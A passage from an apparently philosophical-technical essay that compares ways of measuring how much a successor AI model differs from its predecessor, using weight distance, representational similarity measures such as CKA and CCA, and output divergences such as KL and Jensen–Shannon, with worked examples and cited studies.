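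Weight distance is decent evidence of a model's descent but weak evidence of its psychological features. A fine-tuned model usually stays so close to its parent that researchers can recover family trees of models from their weights. But in the penalty test, the backdoor and the rounding example, the distance the weights moved is a poor guide to how the model's dispositions changed. The Fisher formula explains this mismatch, at least for small movements.

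Weight distance measures how much the weights changed, so a successor at twice the relative distance has not necessarily lost twice as much connectedness. Relating the distance to the models' outputs does not settle what "half as far" means. Along a fixed direction, doubling a small change in the weights roughly quadruples the KL divergence, because the divergence is approximately ½ΔᵀFΔ, which is quadratic in Δ. A successor that is half as far away by Euclidean distance is then about a quarter as far away by KL divergence, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either figure as the degree of connectedness.

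The greatest weakness of weight distance is that it can't compare every pair of models. It subtracts each weight in one model from the weight at the same position in the other, so it is undefined when a successor has more layers or wider ones. Even if two different architectures have the same number of weights, the same position may hold part of the vocabulary table in one network and something quite different in the other. Padding the shorter list of weights with zeros gives a number, but it depends on where the zeros go. The method of Theiss and colleagues can compare networks of different widths, but only with one hidden layer, and tensor similarity compares networks that share the same layered plan. When a developer trains the next generation from scratch on a new architecture, the weight distance between the old and new models is therefore undefined, however closely their behavior matches.

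## Similarity of internal representations

Two networks with different architectures have no matching weights to subtract, but they can still process the same inputs. A researcher can give both of them the same thousand sentences and record the activations at one layer of each in a table, with a row for each sentence and a column for each neuron. The rows of the two tables match, but the columns don't, because one layer may have 1,000 neurons and the other 4,000, and neuron 5 of one network has no particular relation to neuron 5 of the other. Measures of representational similarity therefore compare how the activations for different inputs relate to one another within each network.

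A model's representations are closer to psychological features than its weights are. For example, if harmful and harmless requests lie far apart in some layer of the old model but overlap completely in every layer of its successor, the successor has lost a distinction that the old model could make.

### Which differences to ignore

Let X be the table of one network's internal representations of N inputs. Before comparing X with another table, a researcher has to decide which differences don't matter. Klabunde and colleagues list six kinds of change that a measure may ignore.

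| Change to the representation | New table | What stays the same between inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the neurons | XP | Distances and angles |
| Rotate or reflect | XQ, with QᵀQ = I | Distances and angles |
| Scale everything equally | aX | Angles |
| Apply any invertible linear map | XA | Neither, in general |
| Shift every input by the same vector | X + 1bᵀ | Distances |
| Apply an invertible linear map and a shift (an affine map) | XA + 1bᵀ | Neither, in general |

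Almost everyone ignores the order of the neurons, since their numbering is arbitrary, but researchers disagree about which linear maps to ignore. As Klabunde and colleagues recount, Raghu and colleagues wanted to ignore every invertible linear map, because the network's next linear layer could undo it. Kornblith and colleagues replied that such maps affect training, and that a measure that ignores them fails when neurons outnumber inputs. With 4,000 neurons and 1,000 sentences, for example, some weighted sum of the neurons can usually reproduce any pattern over the sentences, so the measure counts nearly all pairs of tables as equivalent. Kornblith and colleagues recommended ignoring rotations instead.

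Transformers, the networks behind current language models, give a separate reason to ignore rotations. Each block of a transformer reads a running list of numbers, the residual stream, through a matrix W_in and adds its result back through a matrix W_out. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) reviews why the coordinates of this stream are arbitrary. If one rotates the stream from x to Qx, one can replace W_in with W_inQᵀ and W_out with QW_out. The block then computes

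W_in Qᵀ Q x = W_in x

so its nonlinear step receives the same numbers as before, and the result goes back into the stream in rotated form. The hidden numbers change and the output does not. An uneven stretch has no such remedy in general, because transformer blocks first divide the stream by its overall size, and stretching alters that size by different amounts for different inputs.

Inside a block, rotations change the function because a ReLU acts on each neuron separately, with a kink at the point where that neuron switches on. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) uses these kinks to show that if affine maps relate two networks' activations at two successive layers, and the task makes use of every neuron's kink, then each neuron in one network is a rescaled copy of a neuron in the other. Which changes a similarity measure should ignore therefore depends on where in the network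 it is applied.

If a measure is affected by changes that leave a model's function the same, it will show a difference between a model and itself. Karasan (2026) demonstrated this with five language models in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*. Karasan changed each model's hidden coordinates without changing its input-output function, then recomputed parallel analysis, a statistic that estimates how many directions of variation in a set of activations exceed chance. Parallel analysis obtains the chance level by shuffling each neuron's values separately. A rotation preserves the total variation but redistributes it among the neurons, so the chance level shifts. In a controlled version of the test, the estimate changed for 1,141 of 1,200 texts.

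These changes also affected decisions. The full procedure used the statistic to judge whether a retrieved text contained the evidence needed to answer a question, and a change of coordinates reversed a median of 26% of these judgments. Rerunning it with a new random seed and the old coordinates reversed none of 1,200 judgments. Scores that are, by construction, unaffected by rotations stayed the same. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, ran a similar check on probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations to detect some property. After a change of coordinates, probes that could use all products of pairs of neurons kept their scores to machine precision, but probes limited to a few such products did not.

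Ignoring rotations can also hide changes that affect a model's output. If someone rotated the activations at layer 10 and left the later layers as they were, the model would produce nonsense, but a rotation-invariant measure would find layer 10 unchanged. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) makes the related point that these measures compare one layer with another and so cannot detect a rotation relative to the network's final readout. They show which inputs a layer distinguishes, but not how the rest of the network uses the distinction.

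### CKA and its rivals on one example

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, is the most common measure. One first subtracts each column's mean, so that every neuron averages zero over the inputs. For two centered tables X and Y,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where the double bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The entries of YᵀX record how strongly each neuron in one network varies with each neuron in the other.

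The formula can also be read as the cosine similarity of two N × N tables. XXᵀ records how alike each pair of inputs is in the first network, and YYᵀ does the same for the second. The tables are the same size even if the networks have different widths, so CKA can still compare them. CKA runs from 0 to 1 and does not change under rotations or equal scaling, but it can change under other linear maps.

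Canonical correlation analysis, or CCA, finds a weighted sum of the neurons in X and another of the neurons in Y that correlate as highly as possible. It then looks for further pairs that are uncorrelated with those already found, and researchers often average the correlations into one score. CCA ignores all invertible linear maps. The Procrustes distance rotates one table onto the other as closely as possible and measures what is left:

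d(X, Y) = min_Q ‖X − YQ‖

usually after scaling both tables to length 1. Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, comes from neuroscience. It lists the distances between all pairs of inputs in each network and correlates the two lists.

A small example with eight prompts shows how these measures can disagree. The prompts cover every combination of three properties: English or French (u), harmful or harmless (v), and with or without a number (w). If the two options are coded as +1 and −1, the properties are orthogonal vectors of equal length, and each averages zero over the eight prompts. The old model's layer has one neuron that responds to u and one that responds to v, while the new model's layer has one for u and one for w.

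Count the squared length of a feature as 1. The only nonzero entry in YᵀX is then the 1 for u with itself, and XᵀX and YᵀY each have two 1s on the diagonal, so

CKA = 1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5

This seems right, since half of the old features are still there. Now make u three times as large in both models. The entry for u becomes 9, and the norms of XᵀX and YᵀY become √(9² + 1²) = √82:

CKA = 81 / (√82 × √82) ≈ 0.99

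Nothing else has changed. The new model's layer still does not distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, and half of the old features are missing.

| Measure | All features equal | u three times as large |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Mean canonical correlation | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| RSA (correlation of squared distances) | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Procrustes distance after scaling (0 means identical) | 1.00 | 0.45 |

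If two models share one feature, u, and each has a second feature uncorrelated with anything in the other, canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds one perfect correlation and one of zero. CCA gives every direction the same weight, so the size of u doesn't affect this result. In linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), tripling the size of u in both models multiplies its weight by 3⁴, or 81. Parfit wrote that psychological connections vary in strength and number. CCA roughly counts the shared features, which is closer to number, while CKA gives larger features more weight, which is closer to strength. But the size of an activation pattern is a poor measure of the strength of a psychological connection. The language of a prompt might produce large activations in every model, while the tendency to refuse harmful requests could depend on much smaller ones.

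CCA gives a faint random fluctuation the same weight as a major feature, so it is not clearly a better choice than CKA. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) describes a test in which Kornblith and colleagues trained networks with the same architecture from different random starts. CKA detected the similarity between corresponding layers, but several other common measures did not.

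Real networks have a few dominant directions. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared image models with language models on photographs and their captions, and found that three directions carried 80% of the weight in CKA. A small group of inputs can also have too much influence. Davari and colleagues, cited by Murphy and colleagues, showed that CKA can be raised or lowered almost arbitrarily without changing what the network does, for instance by shifting the activations of a subset of inputs.

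The result also depends on the prompts. If all the test prompts had been harmless and free of numbers, v and w would have been constant, centering would have turned them into zeros, and CKA would have been exactly 1. A test of whether a successor has kept a distinction has to include inputs that differ in that respect. Even then, the distinction may be present in a layer without affecting the output. Karasan cites work by Hayne and colleagues in which common similarity measures tracked the information a simple classifier could extract from a layer more closely than the information the network used.

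### Distances, chains and growth

CKA is a cosine, so 1 − CKA can violate the triangle inequality, just as 1 − cos can for weights. For example, if the layers of three models contain u alone, u and v, and v alone, CKA is 0.71 between neighbors and 0 between the first and last. The distance 1 − CKA is then 0.29 for each step but 1 from first to last, which is more than the two steps combined. So even if 1 − CKA is bounded between each model and its successor, the drift across a chain of successors can exceed the sum of those bounds.

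The angle whose cosine is CKA avoids this problem, since it is 45° for each step and 90° from the first model to the last. The Procrustes distance avoids it too. The angle also has a fixed maximum of 90°, reached when the two layers have nothing linear in common. The middle model in this chain still has everything that the first one had, so an angle of 45° should not be read as "half connected".

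Because CKA is symmetric, it gives 0.71 whether the successor gained v or lost it. Linear regression can distinguish these cases. Yamins and Nayebi describe how researchers compare networks with brains by fitting each recorded neuron as a weighted sum of a network's neurons. Applied to two models, the same method would measure how much of the old model's activity can be predicted from the new model's. All of that activity is predictable if the successor gained v, but only half if it lost v. Regression fits connectedness better than a symmetric score because it penalizes only losses, but it still favors large features. In the eight-prompt example with the enlarged u, the new model's activations predict 90% of the variation in the old model's, even though one of the two old features is missing.

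### High scores for random numbers

CKA can be high for two tables that have nothing to do with each other. Murphy and colleagues give an approximation for tables of independent random numbers. When both networks have P neurons and the test has N inputs, it simplifies to

CKA ≈ P / (P + N + 1)

With 1,000 neurons and 1,000 inputs, the score is about 0.5, the same as for the two models that actually shared half their features. With 4,000 neurons it is 0.8. The diagonals of XXᵀ and YYᵀ, where each input is paired with itself, inflate the score. Their entries are large and positive in any network, and they dominate the score when neurons far outnumber inputs.

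A corrected version, debiased CKA, removes this effect and can range from −1 to 1. Murphy and colleagues compared a 1,024-by-1,024 random table with others that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. Standard CKA rose with the number of columns, while debiased CKA correctly stayed near zero. They then compared image classifiers with recordings of the brain activity of people looking at pictures. When they shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the pictures, the standard score hardly fell, but the debiased score dropped to zero.

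Recording only some of the neurons causes the opposite error. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar et al., 2025) shows that the usual correction for limited inputs then underestimates the similarity, and that the error grows with the number of dimensions in the representation. By the paper's formula, two identical representations with 300 equally strong dimensions would score only about 0.40 if one sampled 200 neurons from each. The paper offers an estimator that corrects for limited sampling of both inputs and neurons. The problem matters more for brains than for AI models, since a developer can usually read all of a model's neurons.

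Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose a correction that works for any similarity measure. They shuffle the rows of one table, which breaks the match between inputs but keeps each input's activations together, and compute the score again. They do this 200 times and take as a threshold τ the level that shuffled data exceed only 5% of the time. For a measure whose maximum is 1, the calibrated score is

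s_cal = max( (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

If the threshold is 0.8, a raw score of 0.85 becomes 0.25. Because this shuffling moves whole rows together, it does not introduce the dependence on coordinates that Karasan found in parallel analysis.

Gröger and colleagues also correct for the number of layers in each model. When researchers don't know which layers of two models correspond, they often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 40 layers each give 1,600 comparisons, and the highest of 1,600 chance scores will be well above their average. Gröger and colleagues account for this by repeating the entire search on each shuffled dataset. A fine-tuned successor has the same layers as its parent, so no search is needed. A successor with a new architecture does require a search, and its weights cannot be compared with its parent's.

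More data is easy to collect from language models. With 4,000 neurons and 100,000 tokens, the formula for random numbers gives a similarity of about 0.04. But tokens from the same text are not independent, and Gröger and colleagues warn that grouped data need a shuffle that takes the groups into account.

### What matching outputs imply

If two models always gave the same answers, one might expect their representations to match as well. For the final layer there is a theorem to this effect. A language model computes the probability of the next token y after a text x as

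p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

where f(x) is the final-layer representation, g(y) is a list of weights for token y, and the sum runs over all tokens y′. Choose some reference token y₀. Dividing the probability of y by that of y₀ cancels the sum, and taking logarithms leaves

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀))

Suppose a second model, with f′ and g′, gives exactly the same probabilities for every text. The left side is the same for both models, so the right sides are equal. If the final layer has M neurons, M suitable tokens give M equations, which are enough to solve for f(x). The solution is f(x) = A f′(x), where A is an invertible matrix that does not depend on the text.

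In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) call the main condition diversity. The representations and the token weights must each span all M dimensions. This is easier to satisfy when there are far more tokens than dimensions, as in GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer neurons in its final layer. Lee and Kondor prove a version that allows each token a fixed bonus or penalty in its score, and the two representations then match up to an affine map.

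The theorem is a reason to prefer CCA to CKA for the final layer, because two models with identical outputs can have final layers that differ by a stretch. If the old layer contains u and v and the new one contains 3u and v, later weights can compensate exactly, yet CKA is only 0.78. Judging the successor by CKA would therefore suggest a loss even though the two models give the same outputs on every text.

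A successor's outputs never match its predecessor's exactly, so it matters whether close outputs imply similar representations. Nielsen and colleagues prove that a tiny KL divergence does not guarantee this. They construct two models that cluster inputs by their most likely answer but arrange the clusters differently. Both models favor the same answer to each input but differ in which wrong answers are next most likely. Lengthening the token weights makes both models more certain of the favored answer, which brings their outputs closer. As the length grew from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation between their representations never exceeded 0.001.

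A similar rearrangement happens in practice. Nielsen and colleagues trained an image classifier twice and found the cluster for "truck" between "automobile" and "ship" in one network and between "automobile" and "horse" in the other. The networks had nearly the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the theorem, because the KL divergence between the networks was about 1.1, which isn't small, and they had limited the final representation to two dimensions. But it shows that networks with nearly equal test loss can have quite different representations.

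The theorem holds because KL divergence gives little weight to improbable outputs. Suppose one model gives a token a probability of one in ten thousand and another gives it one in ten million. The log probabilities differ by about 7, but the token adds less than 0.001 to the KL divergence. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) instead measures the distance between logits, the scores that a model computes before turning them into probabilities. For the same family of models, this distance is zero exactly when the representations are equivalent, and a small distance limits how different they can be. Lee and Kondor also state an approximate version of their theorem, in which the error depends on properties of the token weights.

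Nielsen and colleagues define their own distance with a similar but loose guarantee. If the distance is ε, the representations differ by at most 2Mε on a scale with a maximum of 1, where M is the number of neurons in the final layer. For a layer of 4,000 neurons, the bound is uninformative unless ε is below about 0.0001. Their image classifiers were too far apart for the bound to apply.

These results mean that representations can reveal differences that most comparisons of outputs would miss. Two models might give the same ordinary replies but differ in which unlikely replies are most probable. Whether that difference reduces connectedness depends on whether a disposition that almost never shows counts as part of a character. In people it sometimes does, as when an emergency brings out courage that nobody had noticed. The theorems cover only the final layer, and Nielsen and colleagues say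 that extending them to earlier layers would require results that nobody has yet proved.

### Do separately trained models converge?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks' representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality as the networks grow and learn from more data, even if one network learns from images and another from text. To test this, they gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models. More capable language models had representations more similar to those of the vision models. The name alludes to Plato's view that the things we perceive are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

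Larger models are usually wider and deeper, and both properties inflate raw scores. Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiment with 204 pairs of vision and language models and applied their calibration. The raw CKA scores reproduced the original trend, with a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability, but calibration reduced this to 0.45.

A measure of nearest neighbors held up better. For each item, it counts how many of the ten nearest items in one model's representation are also among the ten nearest in the other's. With 1,024 items, two unrelated models would share only about 1% of neighbors, whatever their width. After calibration, the measure's correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are neighbors but not on the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

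Koepke and colleagues think that even the agreement about neighbors is coarse. In a set of 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbors make up about 1% of the set, and many are neighbors only because the set contains nothing closer. In a much larger set, a vision model might match a photograph of a car with one of another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with a caption for the same make of car. When they enlarged the set to 15 million items, the overlap between one vision model's neighbors and one language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62. The agreement between images and text remained stable only when they kept the neighborhood at 1% of the set.

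Koepke and colleagues wrote captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a large labeled collection, and found that agreement between vision and language models stopped improving somewhere between 100 and 250 words. At that point, vision and language models reached 83–92% of the agreement between two vision models by CKA, but only 51–58% by RSA, which takes the whole ordering of distances into account. They also tested 55 language models and found that recent ones no longer follow the original trend on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, although it partly continues on two older benchmarks of language prediction.

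Theorists have also looked for conditions that guarantee convergence. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) calls the original hypothesis an observation and proves a theorem for models that learn from matched pairs of examples. If images and text depict the same world, and the pairs in each relate the same states of that world, an image model and a text model reach the same solution up to a rotation. Language models don't ordinarily learn from pairs chosen this way, which may explain why they only partly align with vision models.

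Yamins and Nayebi argue that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to solve it, so any two solutions are more likely to resemble each other. They prove that if affine maps relate the final layers of two minimal networks that solve a sufficiently hard task, affine maps also relate all the earlier layers. Together with the theorem about identical outputs, this would extend the match from the final layer to the earlier ones. However, minimality is a demanding condition. Their guarantee that individual neurons match covers only as many neurons as the task strictly requires. If a layer has 4,000 neurons and the task needs 1,000, the theorem guarantees a match for a quarter of them. Nobody knows how many neurons the tasks of a large language model strictly require.

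*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring from similar representations that they all represent a single underlying reality. Part of the measured similarity may come from chance correlations, and even a real match does not show what the representations are about. This matters for connectedness because a shared belief requires shared content. Two layers that arrange a set of sentences in the same way draw the same distinctions among them, but the models may use those distinctions for different purposes.

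The dispute over images and text also does not affect the comparison between language models, which matters most for successors. Agreement between language models is very high. Koepke and colleagues gave the image captions to six language models from different families and found that the models' orderings of the captions within a category correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. Lee and Kondor transferred safety-monitoring probes from Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B, a model from a different company, without any labeled examples for Mistral, although the transfer did not cover everything the monitors needed.

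Separately trained models can develop similar internal representations, so a successor that scores 0.95 for similarity to its predecessor may be no closer to it than a competitor's model is. In the same way, two people who learned from the same textbooks will share many beliefs that neither got from the other. Parfit's connectedness requires that the earlier person's psychology cause the later person's, even on the version of his view that allows any kind of cause. The more unrelated models converge, the closer their scores come to those of related models, and the less a high score shows about connectedness.

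Low scores can be more informative than high ones. If unrelated language models score 0.95 on a set of texts and a successor scores 0.6 against its predecessor, the successor has changed in a way that ordinary training on similar data doesn't seem to produce. A low CKA score, however, can also come from stretching the representations without changing the outputs, which is how two models with identical outputs scored 0.78, so that explanation would have to be ruled out first. Image captions are also a weak test, because models from different companies probably differ more in how they represent requests to break the law or questions about themselves. On prompts of that kind, a successor could more easily score higher against its predecessor than against an unrelated model.

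## Divergence between outputs

Anyone who can ask two models the same questions can compare their outputs, even when the developers keep the weights and activations private. Users and testers also observe a model's knowledge and dispositions through its outputs. The simplest comparison is the disagreement rate, the share of questions to which two models give different answers. If they choose different options on 150 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, the rate is 0.15.

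If each model's answer to a given question never varies, the disagreement rate obeys the triangle inequality, because when models A and C differ on a question, any third model B must differ from at least one of them. The rate is only a pseudometric, since two different models can agree on all 1,000 questions. It also doesn't measure how close each model came to answering differently, which a language model's probabilities show.

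### Probabilities of the next token

Suppose a text can continue with one of three tokens. The old model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the new model gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first token is the most likely under both models, so comparing only their most likely tokens shows no disagreement, even though that token's probability has fallen from 0.7 to 0.5.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses all the probabilities. For distributions P and Q over the same tokens y,

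KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log( P(y) / Q(y) )

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. In the example,

KL(old ‖ new) = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.085

KL(new ‖ old) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.2) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.092

One token drawn from the old model therefore gives, on average, 0.085 nats of evidence that it came from the old model rather than the new one. After about 35 tokens, the evidence adds up to 3 nats, or odds of about 20 to 1.

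The two directions of KL divergence can differ greatly. Suppose a successor behaves exactly like the old model half the time and otherwise gives replies that the old model would never give. KL(old ‖ new) is then ln 2, about 0.69, because each of the old replies has become half as likely. KL(new ‖ old) is infinite, because the old model gives the added replies a probability of zero. KL(old ‖ new) fits connectedness better because it averages over the old model's replies, and so penalizes a successor much more for dropping old behavior than for adding new behavior.

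The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence treats both models alike by comparing each with their average, M:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

In the example, M is (0.6, 0.25, 0.15) and the JS divergence is 0.022 nats. JS divergence never exceeds ln 2, whereas KL has no upper limit. For this reason, *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses JS to measure how a model's next-token probabilities shift when the prompt indicates who the user is. In the high-divergence cases the researchers inspected, 20 tokens out of a vocabulary of at least 33,000 accounted for over 90% of the divergence.

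JS divergence can violate the triangle inequality. Suppose one model always refuses a certain request, a second refuses half the time and a third never refuses. The divergence is 0.22 between the first and second models and between the second and third, but 0.69 between the first and third, which is more than the two steps combined. Taking the square root of each divergence makes the steps 0.46 each and the full distance 0.83, which is less than their sum. According to *AdaSD* (2025), this square root, called the Jensen–Shannon distance, is a metric.

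The settings for sampling tokens also affect the distance. *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics* (2026) uses the Jensen–Shannon distance to compare DNA sequence models with one another and text models with one another. The DNA models seemed to agree as closely as the text models did. But keeping only the most probable tokens, as software often does when it generates text, increased the distances between the DNA models and hardly changed those between the text models.

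KL divergence measures how much the probabilities changed, not how much the change matters. A large divergence may reflect only formatting. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), researchers fed one model's replies to two models and looked for the tokens where KL divergence was highest relative to both models' uncertainty. Most of the differences they found were in formatting, such as headings and the notation for formulas. Conversely, "I can help" and "I can't help" can differ by a single token but have opposite meanings.

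### Whole texts and different tokenizers

A model's probability for a whole text is the product of its probabilities for each token, given the tokens before it. The logarithms of these probabilities add up, so the KL divergence between two models generally grows with the length of the text.

*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) estimates this divergence without generating anything. The researchers took 10,000 fixed texts, averaging 972 bytes, and recorded the log probability that each of 1,018 models gave to each text. They then used the approximation

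2 KL(P, Q) ≈ Var( log P(x) − log Q(x) )

where the variance runs over the texts x. It assumes that both models fit the texts well, and it is symmetric for the same reason as the Fisher formula: for small differences the two directions of KL nearly coincide. If one draws the three tokens above from the average distribution M, half the variance is 0.0905, between the true values of 0.085 and 0.092.

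Nine of the ten models nearest to Llama-3-8B had Llama 3 in their names. Their distances from it ranged from 0.003 nats per text, for what appears to be another upload of the same model, to 222. DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight base model was 245 nats from its chat version and 914 from another company's Mistral model. The larger figures are rough because the approximation is meant for models that are close together.

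Models from different developers usually have different tokenizers, the software that splits text into tokens. One tokenizer may split "unhappiness" into "un" and "happiness", and another into "unhapp" and "iness". The models' next-token probabilities then can't be compared directly, but both models still give a probability to the whole text. Researchers divide the divergence by the number of bytes in the text, which does not depend on the tokenizer. For texts of about 975 bytes, a divergence of 1,000 nats per text is 1.48 bits per byte. This is the extra storage needed, per byte of text, to encode one model's text with a code designed for the other. Alternatively, *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) shows that a model that works on tokens can be converted into an equivalent one that works on bytes.

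*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) objects that even scores per byte are biased, because they differ between untrained models with different tokenizers. Suppose one tokenizer splits a text of 1,000 bytes into 250 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,768, and another splits it into 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 262,144. A model that considers every token equally likely needs 15 bits per token with the first tokenizer and 18 with the second, or 3.75 and 3.6 bits per byte. The second model scores better although neither has learned anything. This bias matters when ranking models by quality. It matters less when measuring the distance between models, since untrained models with different tokenizers do produce different distributions of random text.

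### Comparing replies by meaning

Many companies do not release their models' probabilities, and comparing probabilities counts replies as different even when only their wording differs. Researchers therefore often use an encoder, another neural network, to turn each reply into a list of numbers called an embedding. Replies with similar meanings should get similar embeddings. *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space* (Helm, Acharyya and colleagues, 2024) averages the embeddings of repeated replies to each prompt and takes the Euclidean distance between the two models' averages. Averaging hides the spread, so a model that always gives a moderate opinion could look the same as one that alternates between two extremes.

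Embeddings of replies to the same prompt are similar even when the replies share no idea, so a raw similarity score needs a baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) examined a claim that language models converge on the same replies, which was based on treating a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Replies to unrelated prompts had a median similarity of about 0.11, but replies that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt had a median of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of those pairs exceeded 0.8. A successor model's replies may therefore score 0.7 against its predecessor's only because both models answered the same prompts.

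Another method is to sort replies into categories and compare the category frequencies across models. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) compares sixteen models this way, using prompts with no set topic and taking 1 minus the JS divergence as the similarity. Two sizes of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS scored 0.94, and two versions of Qwen3, one trained to reason at length, scored 0.93. These scores depend on the labels. If the only label were "science", a model that mostly discusses black holes and one that mostly discusses beetles would have a similarity of 1. Finer labels would separate them, much as a finer division of beliefs would change a count of Parfit's connections.

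### Thirty-two models from six families

Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, used embeddings to compare 32 models across generations. The models came from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families and were released between February 2019 and early 2026. Each model answered the same 10,000 prompts once. The prompts came from 13 public benchmarks covering general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, reading, truthfulness and programming. An encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, turned each reply into 4,096 numbers.

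Their main distance is the average over prompts of the Euclidean distance between the two models' replies:

d(A, B) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − bᵢ‖

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the embeddings of the replies to prompt i. The proof that this is a pseudometric is short. Euclidean distance is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality for each prompt, and averaging preserves both properties. The average is zero only if every pair of embeddings is identical, but two different models could achieve that on these prompts.

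Qiao and colleagues computed two other distances. For the first, they applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the lists of 10,000 distances, one list for each pair of models, to find the weighting of prompts along which the pairs vary most. They used that weighting to reduce each list to one score, which need not be a metric. For the second, the Gromov–Wasserstein discrepancy, they measured how similar each model's replies are to one another, then found the matching between two models' replies that makes these patterns of similarity most alike, without using which reply answered which prompt. They used only 256 prompts for this distance because it takes a lot of computation.

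| Distance | Models whose nearest neighbor is in the same family | Rank correlation with the main distance |
|---|---|---|
| Average over prompts | 21 of 32 | 1.00 |
| PCA score | 17 of 32 | 0.92 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein | 14 of 32 | 0.77 |

If nearest neighbors were random, about five models would be closest to a model from their own family. All three distances show clear family resemblance relative to this baseline, though the resemblance is weaker when the comparison ignores which prompt each reply answers. Even by the main distance, a third of the models are closest to a model from another family.

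Newer models tended to be closer to models from other families, with a correlation of −0.52 between release date and average distance. GPT-2, the oldest model, is by far the most distant, averaging 88.5 from the others, so it must account for part of this correlation. Qiao and colleagues call the result descriptive evidence that models are becoming more alike and do not claim to know the cause.

To test whether the results depended on the encoder, they embedded all 320,000 replies again with three other encoders, the smallest of which is 1/73 the size of the original. None of the three came from a company whose models they were comparing. The ranking of the 496 pairs of models by distance correlated at 0.92 to 0.93 with the original ranking. Depending on the encoder, 19 to 22 models had a nearest neighbor in the same family, and the correlation with release date was between −0.52 and −0.55.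 GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-72B were outliers with every encoder. Comparing the replies token by token, instead of reducing each to a single embedding, gave a rank correlation of 0.98 with the main distance.

The encoders rank distances in the same order, but each has its own scale. A distance of 20 can be interpreted only if the encoder is known, and two encoders may disagree on whether one successor is twice as far away as another.

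### What the steps between releases show

Qiao and colleagues also measured the distance from each release to the next in its family. The distance from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5 Turbo was much larger than any later one. GPT-2 came out almost four years earlier and had no training in following instructions, so it probably tended to continue the prompts, while GPT-3.5 Turbo answered them. At least on these prompts, the distances from 2024 to 2026 were smaller and broadly similar across families.

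Each step compares a model with the next one by release date, which is not always its replacement. The eight Claude models span the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus lines, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 came out on the same day. The Llama series starts with a model of 8 billion weights and continues with one of 70 billion. Some steps therefore compare models of the same generation or of different sizes.

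Adding up the distances between successive models can also exaggerate the change. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini were the closest pair among all 32 models, at a distance of 6.8. GPT-4o mini was released between them. Since no pair is closer than 6.8, the two steps through GPT-4o mini must total at least 13.6, twice the direct distance. GPT-4.1 mini is closer to GPT-3.5 Turbo than GPT-4o mini is. On Parfit's view, a person can likewise lose a trait and later have one just like it, though the old trait may not have caused the new one.

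The size of a step does not show what changed. Qiao and colleagues point out that changes in data, training or how the model samples tokens could all contribute. The distance is also symmetric, so it does not distinguish losses from gains.

### Which prompts count

The measured divergence between two models' outputs depends on the test prompts. Suppose the KL divergence between a model and its successor averages 0.01 nats on everyday questions and 2 nats on requests to break the law. The average for the same two models is then about 0.03 nats if 1% of the prompts are requests to break the law, and about 1 nat if half of them are.

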